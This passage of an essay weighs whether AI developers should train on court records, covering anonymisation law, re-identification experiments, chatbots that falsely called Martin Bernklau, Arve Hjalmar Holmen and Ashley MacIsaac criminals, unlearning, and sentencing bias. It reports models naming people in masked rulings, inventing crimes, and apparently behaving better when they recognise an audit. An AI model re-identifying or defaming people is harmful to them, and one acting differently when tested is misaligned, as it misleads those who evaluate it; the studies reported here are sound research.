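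The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) ask whether the information relates to a person and whether anyone could identify that person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The risk doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant. The answer can differ between holders of the same data, so a file may be anonymous for a research institute and personal for the hospital that sent it. Data passes safely if it meets three criteria:

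- No Record Isolation: no combination of details in the data belongs to only one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match the record with information about the same person elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific about an individual that does not simply follow from general knowledge.

Data that fails one of these tests may still be anonymous, but whoever masked it has to check whether the failure lets someone single a person out.

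The Board doesn't discuss court rulings, but its test would be hard for many of them to pass. A ruling describes one dispute in detail, so it will nearly always fail the first criterion, and a single newspaper report can make it fail the second. Courts publish to everyone, so the people who might identify a party include the investigative journalists, neighbours and colleagues the Board lists. The Swiss court, by contrast, accepts that someone familiar with a case may recognise a party. Switzerland is not in the EU, so its courts can keep this more lenient standard.

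The Board counts a simple web search as a means of identification and expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of more elaborate methods. It warns that the chance of identification usually grows over time and recommends rechecking periodically. A ruling that was anonymous in 2019 may therefore be personal data now, even if its text hasn't changed.

The Board's rule on mixed data matters most to a developer. If even one person in a dataset is identifiable, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data unless its holder handles the parts separately. Among a million masked rulings, some will name or describe someone recognisable, so a European developer could not safely assume that the GDPR doesn't apply to the collection. The developer could still train on it, but would need a legal basis and would have to meet the law's other duties.

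### What a model remembers and what it looks up

A model can link a masked ruling to a name by recalling a named story from its training data that fits the facts, or by searching the web for one. Wen and Li measured the difference by turning search off. Three models with public weights, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still named the right person in 15% to 28% of the interviews. Search improved the results of every model they tested with and without it.

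Those interviews were new, artificial text, so no model could have learned them in training. Whatever the models had learned about the people in them came from other pages. Similarly, if someone pasted a masked ruling into a chatbot, the name would come from a source such as a newspaper or an employer's website. Leaving court records out of training would not stop a model from learning the name from those sources, and it would have no effect on search.

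Exclusion would close a narrower gap, the one left when a court misses a name or a lower court leaves in a detail that the appeal court masked. When Deuber and colleagues checked the students' answers, they found that about a third of the sources the students had relied on were the decision itself or decisions connected to it. A model trained on both versions of a case might learn the facts from one and the name from the other. Leaving out both would prevent this, but so would running a second masking program on the text before training, and that would keep the legal reasoning. A model with search switched on could still find the faulty version online.

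The risk also depends on what information the user starts with. A landlord usually starts with a tenant's name, and a properly masked ruling gives a model nothing to associate with that name. Masked rulings are therefore among the safest court records to train on, and excluding them would protect privacy less than excluding American filings that include names.

Developers can make their training copies safer than the published text. Evert considers realistic invented details suitable for text that language models will read, and they preserve the sense of a judgment better than black bars do. Wen and Li found that replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate of re-identification, although some models treated the contradictions as transcript errors. A court cannot publish a judgment with false facts, but a developer who wants a model to learn how judges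 reason about negligence doesn't need the real town or date.

Protecting people from being identified through search requires controls on what a model does when someone uses it. Wen and Li added an instruction to protect privacy on a sample of interviews that models had been able to identify, and the success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, the largest drop from any defence they tried. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, and 58% of them still described the person's distinguishing details. Courts can also test a ruling before they publish it. Deuber and colleagues suggest that two members of staff take turns, one masking a decision and the other quickly trying to undo the masking. A court could now give the second job to a search agent, at a cost of a few dollars per ruling if the prices in the 2026 studies hold for court text.

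## Chatbots that linked named people to crimes

Since 2023, chatbots and AI search summaries have described several innocent people as criminals, which could mislead a landlord or employer checking their past.

### Martin Bernklau and Copilot

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, in south-west Germany, for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, to see how it would describe his articles. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot replied that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had confessed in court to abusing children. Other answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and as a man who cheated widows. These descriptions belonged to defendants whose trials he had reported. Copilot also supplied his address, his phone number and a route to his home.

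In a German television report transcribed on alugha, a video translation site, Bernklau read out another version, in which he was a 37-year-old drug addict and hostage-taker. The change of age and crime suggests that Copilot was attaching different defendants to his name rather than repeating one faulty source. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, Copilot's citations included irrelevant videos about the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem.

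Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but prosecutors in Tübingen declined to act because no real person had written the accusations. After Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft, the claims disappeared, but they returned a few days later. Microsoft pointed to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. It later gave Copilot a fixed reply about Bernklau that explained the error and cleared him of the crimes (Nieman Lab, *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials*, 2024). Ibrahim reported in May 2026 that Bernklau's attempt at legal action had initially failed (*AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*).

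### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and ChatGPT

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, has never been accused of a crime. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a story in which his sons, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in December 2020, and he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. Holmen does have three sons, and the gap between their ages is close to the one in the story, according to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Austrian privacy group filed for him with Norway's data protection authority on March 20, 2025. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the group also searched newspaper archives and found no real case behind the story.

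Holmen had already complained to OpenAI and received a template answer. OpenAI then released a model that could search the web, and noyb accepted that this might make a repeat less likely. The complaint relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle, which requires whoever controls personal data to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. In it, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

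Much of the complaint is about which country should decide it. noyb argued that OpenAI's small Dublin office had no real power over the model, so Norway could act itself. But by the end of June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

### Ashley MacIsaac and Google

In December 2025 a First Nation near Halifax, Canada, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing a Google AI summary about him. The summary falsely said he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring someone over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac learned that the claims came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have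 defamed him*. The First Nation apologised publicly. A Google spokesperson said the company uses such mistakes to improve its systems.

MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million, arguing that the company had designed the feature defectively. He dropped the case on July 29 without giving a public reason (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*), before any court had examined his claims.

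In 2026, a Munich court ruled on responsibility in a case brought by two publishers that Google's summaries had linked to scams. The judges rejected Google's argument that it was protected as a search engine passing on other people's content, because the summary was a new statement in Google's own words (University of Technology Sydney, 2026). The order carries fines of up to €250,000 per breach (Gesetze Bayern, 2026). It is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal. If it stands, people in Bernklau's position could sue the company in a civil court without finding a human author.

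### How a name becomes tied to a crime

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that models are biased towards learning which words tend to occur together rather than what the words assert. "Bernklau reported on the abuse trial" and "Bernklau was the defendant in the abuse trial" share most of their words but assert different things. After he had written hundreds of articles, the words most strongly associated with his name were about crime.

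AI systems can wrongly link people to crimes when their names appear in reports of an offence because of their work. According to UTS, Google's AI summaries in 2025 named a Sydney newspaper illustrator as the alleged killer in a historical child murder because the illustrator was credited on a story about the case. Prakash (2023) reported that ChatGPT had told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it.

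German reporting conventions may have made things worse for Bernklau. German newspapers usually shorten or omit the name of an accused person, so his byline was probably the only full name in many of his articles. Similarly, a developer who masked only the defendants' names in court text might teach a model to connect the lawyers, judges and expert witnesses with the crimes.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of how a frequent association can defeat a stated fact. Suppose a model must choose between a correct answer and a tempting wrong one that it met more often in training. Under their assumptions:

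P(wrong answer) ÷ P(correct answer) ≳ frequency of the wrong association ÷ frequency of the correct one

The assumption that nothing else in the question helps the model to choose is often false, but the tests show that the effect is real. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions, each with a biography that fitted two scientists and a final fact that ruled out one of them. In one version of the test, with web search off, error rates ranged from 2.5% to about 37% across eight setups of models from four developers. Many of the models that chose wrongly gave the deciding fact correctly when asked about it separately. In one of the paper's examples, the question describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", but a model may still answer Einstein. A sentence saying that a jury did not convict someone has the same structure.

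This doesn't explain Holmen's case, since nobody has found any text that connects him with a killing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper, shows that a model will make mistakes about isolated facts even if every sentence in its training data is true. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, a model that hasn't yet been trained as an assistant should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Most facts about private people are isolated in this way.

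Further training teaches models to decline such questions, but it can fail. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declined to answer by default. Recognising a name switched that default off, and if the model knew nothing else about the person, it could invent a plausible answer. ChatGPT may have done something similar with Holmen, though that is a guess. His home town may not have come from the training data either, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a likely setting for a made-up Norwegian story.

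Recent models seem more careful. The developers of Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, tested a new version for defamation of private people before releasing it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model refused the vast majority of such requests. It also nearly always rejected a question that falsely assumed a lawsuit had happened, except in the one less widely used language they tested. Such refusals protect people like Holmen, but they would not have stopped Google from summarising articles about the wrong MacIsaac.

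### Did court text cause these errors?

Nobody has traced any of these errors to a court record. Bernklau's name was in newspapers, and German judgments do not name the journalists in the courtroom. MacIsaac's false convictions came from online articles. The source of Holmen's is unknown, and because OpenAI does not publish its training data, nobody outside the company can rule out that court text contributed to the general pattern of the false story about him.

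Most of these cases also involved search. Google's summaries draw on search results, and a guest on the German television programme explained that Copilot combined results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, with an OpenAI model. Removing court records from the training data would not have changed those search results. It might not even have changed the story about Holmen, because news reports and crime fiction describe many fathers who kill their children.

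American court text could still lead to errors like the one about Bernklau. A public defender may be named on hundreds of criminal dockets, and a medical examiner in hundreds of murder cases. It is not known whether models confuse these people with defendants, but a developer could easily test this by asking a model about them.

Exclusion would also leave news reports as the main source on most prosecutions. Defenders reply that court text is more accurate. That is true of judgments, which normally state the outcome, but less true of dockets and filings, which repeat the charge far more often than an acquittal. By Hu and colleagues' reasoning, adding all of that text could strengthen the wrong association. A developer who wanted models to get outcomes right would do better to keep only the judgments, or to put the final result at the top of every document in a case.

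### Records that were once accurate

Chatbots can also link people to crimes through records that were once accurate but are now outdated. If an appeal court overturns a conviction in June, a model trained in March will not reflect that in its answers unless it looks the case up.

Expungement and sealing are harder still, because they are meant to remove the record itself from view. In the United States, sealing usually hides a file from the public while courts and police keep access to it. Expungement goes further and in some states destroys the file, though states use the two words inconsistently. Most states require a petition. In 2018 Pennsylvania became the first to pass a law that seals some records automatically after a period without new convictions, and other states have followed.

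These laws bind courts and agencies much more than they bind anyone who already has a copy of a record. In *Martin v. Hearst Corporation* (2015), a woman sued several news organisations that had kept reports of her arrest online after the state dropped the charges. A Connecticut statute treats people in her position as never having been arrested, but a federal appeals court ruled against her because the statute did not make a true report of a past event false. A chatbot's developer could raise the same defence in Connecticut if the chatbot repeated such an arrest, although the defence might be weaker if the chatbot left out the dropped charges.

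Juvenile cases reach training sets less often because most American juvenile courts keep their files closed. But when a state tries a teenager as an adult, the file is usually public from the start, and the press may print the teenager's name. If a court seals the case, it may do so years later, after copies have already spread.

Since the end of 2022, people in Italy whose cases ended in acquittal or dismissal have been able to ask the court to add a note to the decision. One version of the note bars search engines from showing the decision in response to the person's name. The other supports a request to remove results that already appear. The decision itself stays public, so a lawyer researching fraud can still find it. This works because a search engine can remove the link between a name and a page from its index. The same approach could work for a chatbot that retrieves documents through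 such an index, but it has no obvious equivalent for what a model has already learned.

### Why a model cannot simply delete an entry

A clerk who receives a sealing order can look up the case number in a court database and delete the entry. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a dispute in which OpenAI said it could not look up a person's data in its training data this way. A Dutch user had asked for all the personal data that OpenAI had used in training. The company answered that its training data had no index by person. It could search for a specific identifier such as an email address, and had found no trace of the user's, but such a search would not catch every mention. It offered to filter the user's verified details out of future training. The regulator closed the complaint after the user did not reply to its last letter.

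That exchange was about finding text in the training data, which is easier than finding it in the weights. Court records are easier to find there than most text because they have case numbers, which news reports of the same case lack. A developer who kept the number with each document could remove a sealed case from the next training set in minutes, without guessing which John Smith a request was about.

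The existing model would still need correcting, but nobody will pay to retrain it for one person, so in practice the correction waits until the developer builds its next model. Frequent new releases shorten the wait for users of commercial chatbots, but they don't correct older models whose weights anyone can download and keep.

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular text without starting again. The simplest method runs training in reverse on that text, so that each step raises the loss instead of lowering it:

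new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

On its own, this soon ruins the model, so the developer combines it with ordinary training on text that the model should keep. *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models with 7 billion weights. Most of the methods could suppress the chosen text to some extent, but they often damaged the model's general abilities and worked poorly when requests came one after another. Courts seal files every day, so a developer who relied on unlearning would face a steady stream of such requests.

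Unlearning often only hides the information. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of unlearned models to a coarser scale, a routine step that lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve general ability retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% afterwards. The methods had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on others.

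Imperfect unlearning might still protect a tenant whose landlord uses a commercial chatbot, because the landlord cannot round or retrain the model's weights. It would be a poor safeguard for a model with public weights. Unlearning also requires a source document. No article claimed that Bernklau abused children, so removing that claim from the model would mean teaching it the truth about him or weakening what it learned from his own journalism.

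Leaving text out from the start seems to last longer than adding protections after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on that material, far more than models protected only after training. This is the best technical evidence for excluding sensitive court text beforehand, and it applies most directly to facts that appear nowhere else, such as a diagnosis in a sealed exhibit. The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a chatbot that found the exhibit through a search could repeat it.

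### Filters on the output

Developers who need a quick fix usually block or replace the answer, as Microsoft did with its fixed reply about Bernklau. OpenAI has used a cruder method. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to print certain names, including Brian Hood's. Such filters are easy to add and take effect at once, but they also block answers about other people with the same name. According to heise online, OpenAI's position was that blocking data about a complainant would affect everything about that person, not only the false part.

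Correcting an answer works better than blocking it when the accusation is false and already well known. Microsoft's reply repeated the charges against Bernklau to deny them, which did him little further harm because he had taken the story to the press himself. A similar notice about a sealed conviction would defeat the purpose of sealing it, since any employer who asked would learn that there was a record. Even a refusal could be a clue if the chatbot answered freely about everyone else. A filter for sealed records would have to give the same reply that the chatbot gives about someone it has no information on. The developer would also need a current list of the people to protect, which would amount to a register of sealed cases, and courts have good reason not to give that to an AI company.

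## Sentencing disparities and what models learn from them

Critics of inclusion also fear that models will learn biased sentencing from court records, and masking names would not fully prevent this. Their concern supports exclusion only if models learn the bias from those records rather than from the rest of the web.

### Longer sentences by race and sex

The best American figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023), an independent agency within the judicial branch. Its latest report on demographic differences covers more than 300,000 people sentenced in federal courts in fiscal years 2017 to 2021. The Commission compared their sentences after controlling for the personal and offence characteristics it had data on.

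| Comparison | All sentences | Likelihood of probation | Prison terms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men with White men | 13.4% longer | 23.4% lower | 4.7% longer |
| Hispanic men with White men | 11.2% longer | 26.6% lower | 1.9% longer |
| Hispanic women with White women | 27.8% longer | 29.7% lower | 5.9% shorter |
| Women with men | 29.2% shorter | 39.6% higher | 11.3% shorter |

Most of the racial gap in sentencing arises when judges decide whether to imprison someone. Among the 94% of people sentenced who went to prison, the gap was much smaller and was mostly in short sentences. Black men's sentences were 6.8% longer than White men's for terms of 18 months or less, and about 1% shorter for terms of more than five years.

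These percentages don't isolate prejudice by judges. Judge Carlton Reeves, who chairs the U.S. Sentencing Commission, acknowledged that the commission lacked data on decisions by police and prosecutors. If two men do the same thing and a prosecutor files a heavier charge against one of them, the resulting gap in their sentences disappears from the statistics once an analyst controls for the charge.

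Leaving out controls misleads in the other direction. Women's sentences averaged 33 months in fiscal 2025 and men's 53, a difference of 38%, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. But 71% of the women had little or no criminal record, compared with 47% of the men. In the Commission's previous report, for 2012 to 2016, Black men's sentences were 19.1% longer than those of similar White men, according to Gilna's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report*. The Commission has since changed its methods, so the fall to 13.4% may not mean that courts have become fairer.

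The measured size of the disparity also depends on which cases are treated as equal. *Federal Criminal Sentencing* (Topaz, Ning and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than half a million federal sentences from 2006 to 2020 and found that Black defendants received about 19 months more than White defendants on average. Demographic factors and elements of the sentencing guidelines, the official rules that set a recommended range based on the offence and criminal record, accounted for nearly 17 of those months. Those 17 months can still be unfair. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents collect longer criminal records and receive longer sentences, even from a judge who follows the guidelines perfectly. Fourteen federal districts also showed differences that neither the guidelines nor demographics explained.

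Names seem to account for some of the disparity. *Does Jamal Receive a Harsher Sentence Than James* reports that inmates with more stereotypically Black first names had received longer sentences, even after controls that included criminal record. Inmates whose names were one standard deviation above average on this measure had received sentences 409 days longer than those whose names were one standard deviation below. Judges in an experiment showed the same tendency. Masking defendants' names in training data would therefore weaken one link between race and sentence, as well as protect privacy.

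### How judges write

Researchers have also looked for bias in the wording of judgments. Their main tool is the word embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers that represents a word by the company it keeps, so that words common in similar contexts get similar numbers. To test for racial bias, they measure how close names typical of each group sit to pleasant and unpleasant words:

score of a name = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

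*d* = (average score of group 1 − average score of group 2) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

In *Racial bias in legal language*, Rice, Rhodes and Nteta (2019) built word embeddings from more than a million American appellate opinions. They found that African American names were closer to unpleasant words and European American names were closer to pleasant ones.

Court opinions are not clearly more biased than ordinary web text, though. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, repeated the exercise on 12 million opinions going back to 1650 and compared the results with earlier ones for web pages. On racially typical names, *d* was 0.88 for the opinions and 1.41 for the web. On the association of men with careers and women with families, it was 1.75 for the opinions and 1.81 for the web. The two sets of embeddings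 came from different algorithms, and the opinions also scored lower on a harmless control test about flowers and insects, so the 0.88 may partly reflect a less sensitive measurement. Even so, the comparison does not support the idea that court text would make a general model more prejudiced than web text already does.

The bias was different when Matthews and colleagues used legal vocabulary. Surnames common among Asian and Pacific Islander Americans were close to pleasant words but far from favourable legal ones, and words for women were closer to "deny" than words for men were. Leaving out old cases hardly helped. Embeddings built only from opinions from 2000 to 2020 still associated Black and Hispanic surnames with unfavourable legal words and with denial, so a developer would not solve the problem by dropping everything before the civil rights era.

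An embedding can't separate a judge's prejudice from a court's caseload. If prisoners file many weak petitions without a lawyer, and prisons hold a disproportionate number of Black men, Black men's surnames will end up near "denied" even if every judge is fair. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi (2024) avoided this problem in *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* by linking each judge's language to that judge's conduct. They built a separate embedding from the opinions of each of 139 federal appeals judges and measured how strongly it associated men with careers and women with families. These courts assign cases almost at random, so judges who used more stereotyped language did not get a different mix of cases.

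A judge one standard deviation higher on this scale was 1 percentage point more likely to reverse a female trial judge than a male one, a gap equal to about 5% of the usual reversal rate. Such a judge was also 4.1 points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights. The wording of opinions is therefore related to how judges behave, and a model trained on opinions could pick up that wording. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that some opinions in the Pile of Law rest on precedents from discriminatory legal regimes, though they think recent legal text doesn't contain openly derogatory language.

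### Models as judges and jurors

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* the best-known experiment on biased legal decisions by models, though it is now mostly of historical interest. They gave language models short texts in either African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race. In some tests, the text was the only information the models had about the defendant in an invented criminal trial. The models convicted speakers of African American English more often and, in murder cases, more often chose death over life imprisonment.

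*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when race was explicit, but still made negative judgments when only dialect implied it. The gap was widest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the newer models of the time, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback.

Later models still show dialect prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on matched sentences, and all 19 rated the version in African American English as less professional and angrier. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models from ten institutional and national settings, but it measured the probabilities that models gave to words such as "aggressive", not decisions about anyone.

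Tests closer to the courtroom disagree with one another. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found almost nothing. They wrote 3,000 short cases in ten fields, one of them criminal justice, and put each to a model twice, changing only a detail that should not matter. "James Smith" might become "Jamal Washington". They then counted the pairs in which the decision changed:

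flip rate = pairs with a changed decision ÷ all pairs

Across 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, changing the name or race flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Trivial rewording flipped about 5%, so the effect of race was indistinguishable from noise. Prestige had a larger effect, with an expert's credentials flipping 22.6% of investment decisions.

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reports pervasive bias in the sentences that 16 models proposed, most pronounced for demographic facts. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese judgments and changed one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity or whether the trial was public, which produced 177,100 versions of the facts. They asked the models for a sentence and estimated each changed fact's effect on the logarithm of the sentence in months, comparing each case only with altered copies of itself.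 Newer or larger models did no better.

The difference between the two designs probably explains much of the disagreement. Basu and Chakraborty made the model choose between fixed options, and a model can be slightly biased against a defendant without changing its choice. A model that recommended prison terms 4.7% longer for Black men, the same gap the Commission found, could still give identical answers in every pair. Their sample was also small, with ten cases per model for each combination of field and bias. When they built cases from the real records of defendants assessed by a risk-scoring tool called COMPAS, GPT-5.2 changed its decision more often than the 11 models did overall on invented cases. That compares one model with 11, but it suggests that invented cases may understate the problem. The study by Hu, Xue and colleagues also has limits, because it used Chinese law and models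 that are now more than a year old.

Models may also behave better because they can tell that someone is testing them. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, but none about courts. They varied only the applicant's name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable difference. The method did detect artificial disparities that they planted as a check. But the models recognised an obvious audit nearly every time, and the order in which candidates appeared mattered as much as any demographic effect.

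Other studies had models play a role in a trial. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) collected 432,000 decisions from 20 models acting as jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. The simulated jurors were generally harsher on defendants whose background differed from their own. Since the prompts told the models whom to imitate, this shows that they can reproduce how such jurors are expected to behave, but it is little evidence of how they would judge without a role.

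*Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal, varying the strength of the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant was. Sympathy had swayed real judges, but it did not sway GPT-4o, even after the researchers told it to take sympathy into account. The follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), notes that other leading models also tended to follow the law and disregard nonlegal factors. Neither study tested race or sex in these comparisons, so they cannot settle whether models discriminate, but they show that a model trained on many judgments need not decide as judges do.

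Equal treatment also doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) tested how models that read both text and photographs decide bail for Black and White men and women. In all four groups, the models refused bail to a large majority of the applicants who deserved it, and they expressed high confidence in about 68% of those mistakes.

### Did court records teach them?

These experiments measure what models output, and none shows that court records are the cause. For dialect prejudice, the cause probably lies elsewhere. Judges write in standard English, so the African American English in training data comes mainly from social media and forums. Little of it remains even from those sources, because the filters developers use to clean web text remove it disproportionately. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

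Two results from *LLMs on Trial* suggest different answers to whether models learn bias from court judgments. More accurate predictions of real judges' sentences were associated with more bias, as one would expect if the models were copying the courts. But a model's country of origin made no significant difference. Chinese developers have probably trained on far more Chinese judgments than American developers have, so if those judgments were the main source of the bias, Chinese models should show more of it. Both inferences are weak without knowing what each model was trained on.

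A direct answer requires comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without court text. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for bias or for legal skill. The closest study examines other sources.

Removing a source from the training data does not reliably remove a bias. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 25 small models that differed only in their training data. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one stereotyped and one not, and scored bias as how often the model assigned a higher probability to the stereotyped one, so 50% is neutral. Removing Reddit moved the gender score closer to neutral on both of their benchmarks, but it raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Removing a collection of instruction-following tasks lowered the overall score on one benchmark but raised the score for stereotypes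 about physical appearance.

Their other results affect how the test should be run. In one model, bias appeared within roughly the first 7% of initial training, at about the time the model learned to handle language, and later training as an assistant largely preserved it. Fixing the data is therefore more promising than fixing the finished model. Ten models that differed only in their random starting point varied by 19.44 percentage points on stereotypes about physical appearance, so a difference between one model trained with court text and one trained without it could easily be due to chance.

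*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) includes the control that such a test would need. The researchers removed all the toxic sentences, 3.39% of a small training set, and bias fell significantly. When they instead removed the same number of harmless sentences, performance dropped by the same amount but bias did not fall as much, so the reduction in bias came from removing toxic content rather than from having less text.

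For court records, this would require four models. Three are the ones that would measure legal skill: one trained on all the court records, one on masked records and one on none. The fourth would keep all the court records but leave out an equal amount of other text. The masking would also have to cover addresses and mentions of race, and developers would need to train each version several times from different random starts.

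The researchers would then give each version of the model pairs of cases that differ only in the defendant's race, sex or dialect, and ask for a sentence in months. If the gap in sentences shrank only in the models trained on masked court records or no court records, that would be good evidence that the records caused it. The 1-billion-weight models that Yahia and colleagues used would be cheap enough for this, but models that small can barely reason about a case, so a convincing result would need larger, more expensive ones.

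*Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries* (2023) compared summaries of British judgments by legal and general models. The legal models used words related to Black people slightly more often than words related to White people, while the general models used neither. This doesn't show that legal training data caused the difference, because the models differed in much else. British judgments also discuss the Race Relations Acts for good reason, so mentioning race in a summary is not necessarily a sign of bias.

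### How the usual sentence passes on a gap

Even without that experiment, a hypothetical example shows how the harm would work. Suppose judges sentence 100 defendants from group A and 100 from group B whose cases are identical in every legally relevant respect. They give probation to 40 defendants in group A and 30 in group B, and send everyone else to prison for 20 months. Counting probation as zero months, the average sentence is 12 months for group A and 14 months for group B, which is about 17% longer.

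Now train a model on these outcomes. If it gives probation a probability *q* for members of group B, its average loss on them is

−(0.3 × log *q* + 0.7 × log(1 − *q*))

The model's loss for group B is lowest, at 0.611, when *q* is 0.3. If the model treated group B like group A and set *q* to 0.4, its loss would rise to 0.632. Training therefore penalises the model for treating the groups equally, because equal treatment inaccurately predicts what these judges did.

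Deleting the group from the record does not fully solve this if other details in the text correlate with group membership. Suppose 80% of group A live in the west of the city and 80% of group B in the east. The model can then learn only that judges gave probation to 38% of defendants from the west and 32% from the east.

| What the model sees | Probation, group A | Probation, group B | Average sentence, A | Average sentence, B |
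|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 40% | 30% | 12.0 months | 14.0 months |
| Only the neighbourhood | 36.8% | 33.2% | 12.6 months | 13.4 months |
| Neither | 35% | 35% | 13.0 months | 13.0 months |

Masking the group alone removes about two-thirds of the gap, and masking the neighbourhood as well removes the rest. Real records contain many hints about a person's group, including names, schools, employers and the wording of a witness statement, so masking software would have to find most of them.

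What a user sees also depends on how the model picks its answer. If it always gives the most likely outcome, it recommends prison for everyone in this example, and the gap disappears. But if the judges had given probation to 55% of group A and 45% of group B, the model would recommend probation for everyone in A and prison for everyone in B, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 100.

Whether the learned gap does harm depends on what the user asks. A defendant from group B who is deciding whether to accept a plea deal needs to know that local judges tend to imprison people like him, and a model that left this out would give him bad advice. A judge who asks the same model what sentence to impose would pass the old disparity on to a new defendant. Excluding court records would make the model worse at advising defendants, and it is a crude way to keep judges from repeating past disparities.

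A more direct option for developers of tools for judges is to have a model extract the relevant facts from a case and let a fixed rule make the decision. When Basu and Chakraborty tested this, flips fell by a median of 49% across nine models, although GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7% to 6.2%. In sentencing, the obvious rule is the guidelines. Applying them this way would stop a model from reacting to a name, but it would not remove the 17 months that Topaz and colleagues attribute to the guidelines and demographics.

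### Would exclusion hide the evidence?

Defenders of inclusion reply that we know about these disparities because courts and agencies publish what judges do, so developers who keep the records out of training data may make discrimination harder to see.

Research on sentencing disparities depends on published court records. Topaz and colleagues worked from a public database, and Ash and colleagues could not have measured 139 judges without their signed opinions. The French ban on profiling judges would make that kind of study a crime in France. But none of these researchers got their data from a general model. To compare like with like, an auditor needs to know how many cases there were, which ones are missing, and the offence and criminal record in each. A model's weights contain no list or count of cases. Someone who asks a chatbot whether judges in Ohio sentence Black defendants more harshly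 will get an answer based mostly on what people have written about the subject, and that material would stay in the training data if court records were excluded.

Auditing court records also requires personal details that are better left out of training data. Matthews and colleagues used census surname data to estimate race, so masking surnames in the published opinions would have blocked their study, while masking them only in a developer's copy would not have affected it. This is a strong argument for leaving the public record as it is and changing only what goes into training.

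The wording of any exclusion rule therefore matters. Rice, Matthews, Ash and their co-authors all trained embeddings on court opinions. These are tiny models built for one purpose, but a rule against "training AI on court records" would cover them unless it were limited to general models.

The audit argument is stronger where models help read the records. Much of what an auditor needs, such as whether the defendant had a lawyer or apologised, appears only in prose. Hu, Xue and colleagues used language models to find some of these facts in Chinese judgments and had legal experts check the results. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) evaluates AI for analysing sentencing bias in claims under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence as racially biased. A model that has never trained on judgments might do this work badly.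 That supports training on judgments, with names masked if necessary, but gives little reason to train on dockets or hearing lists, which an auditor can load into a database.

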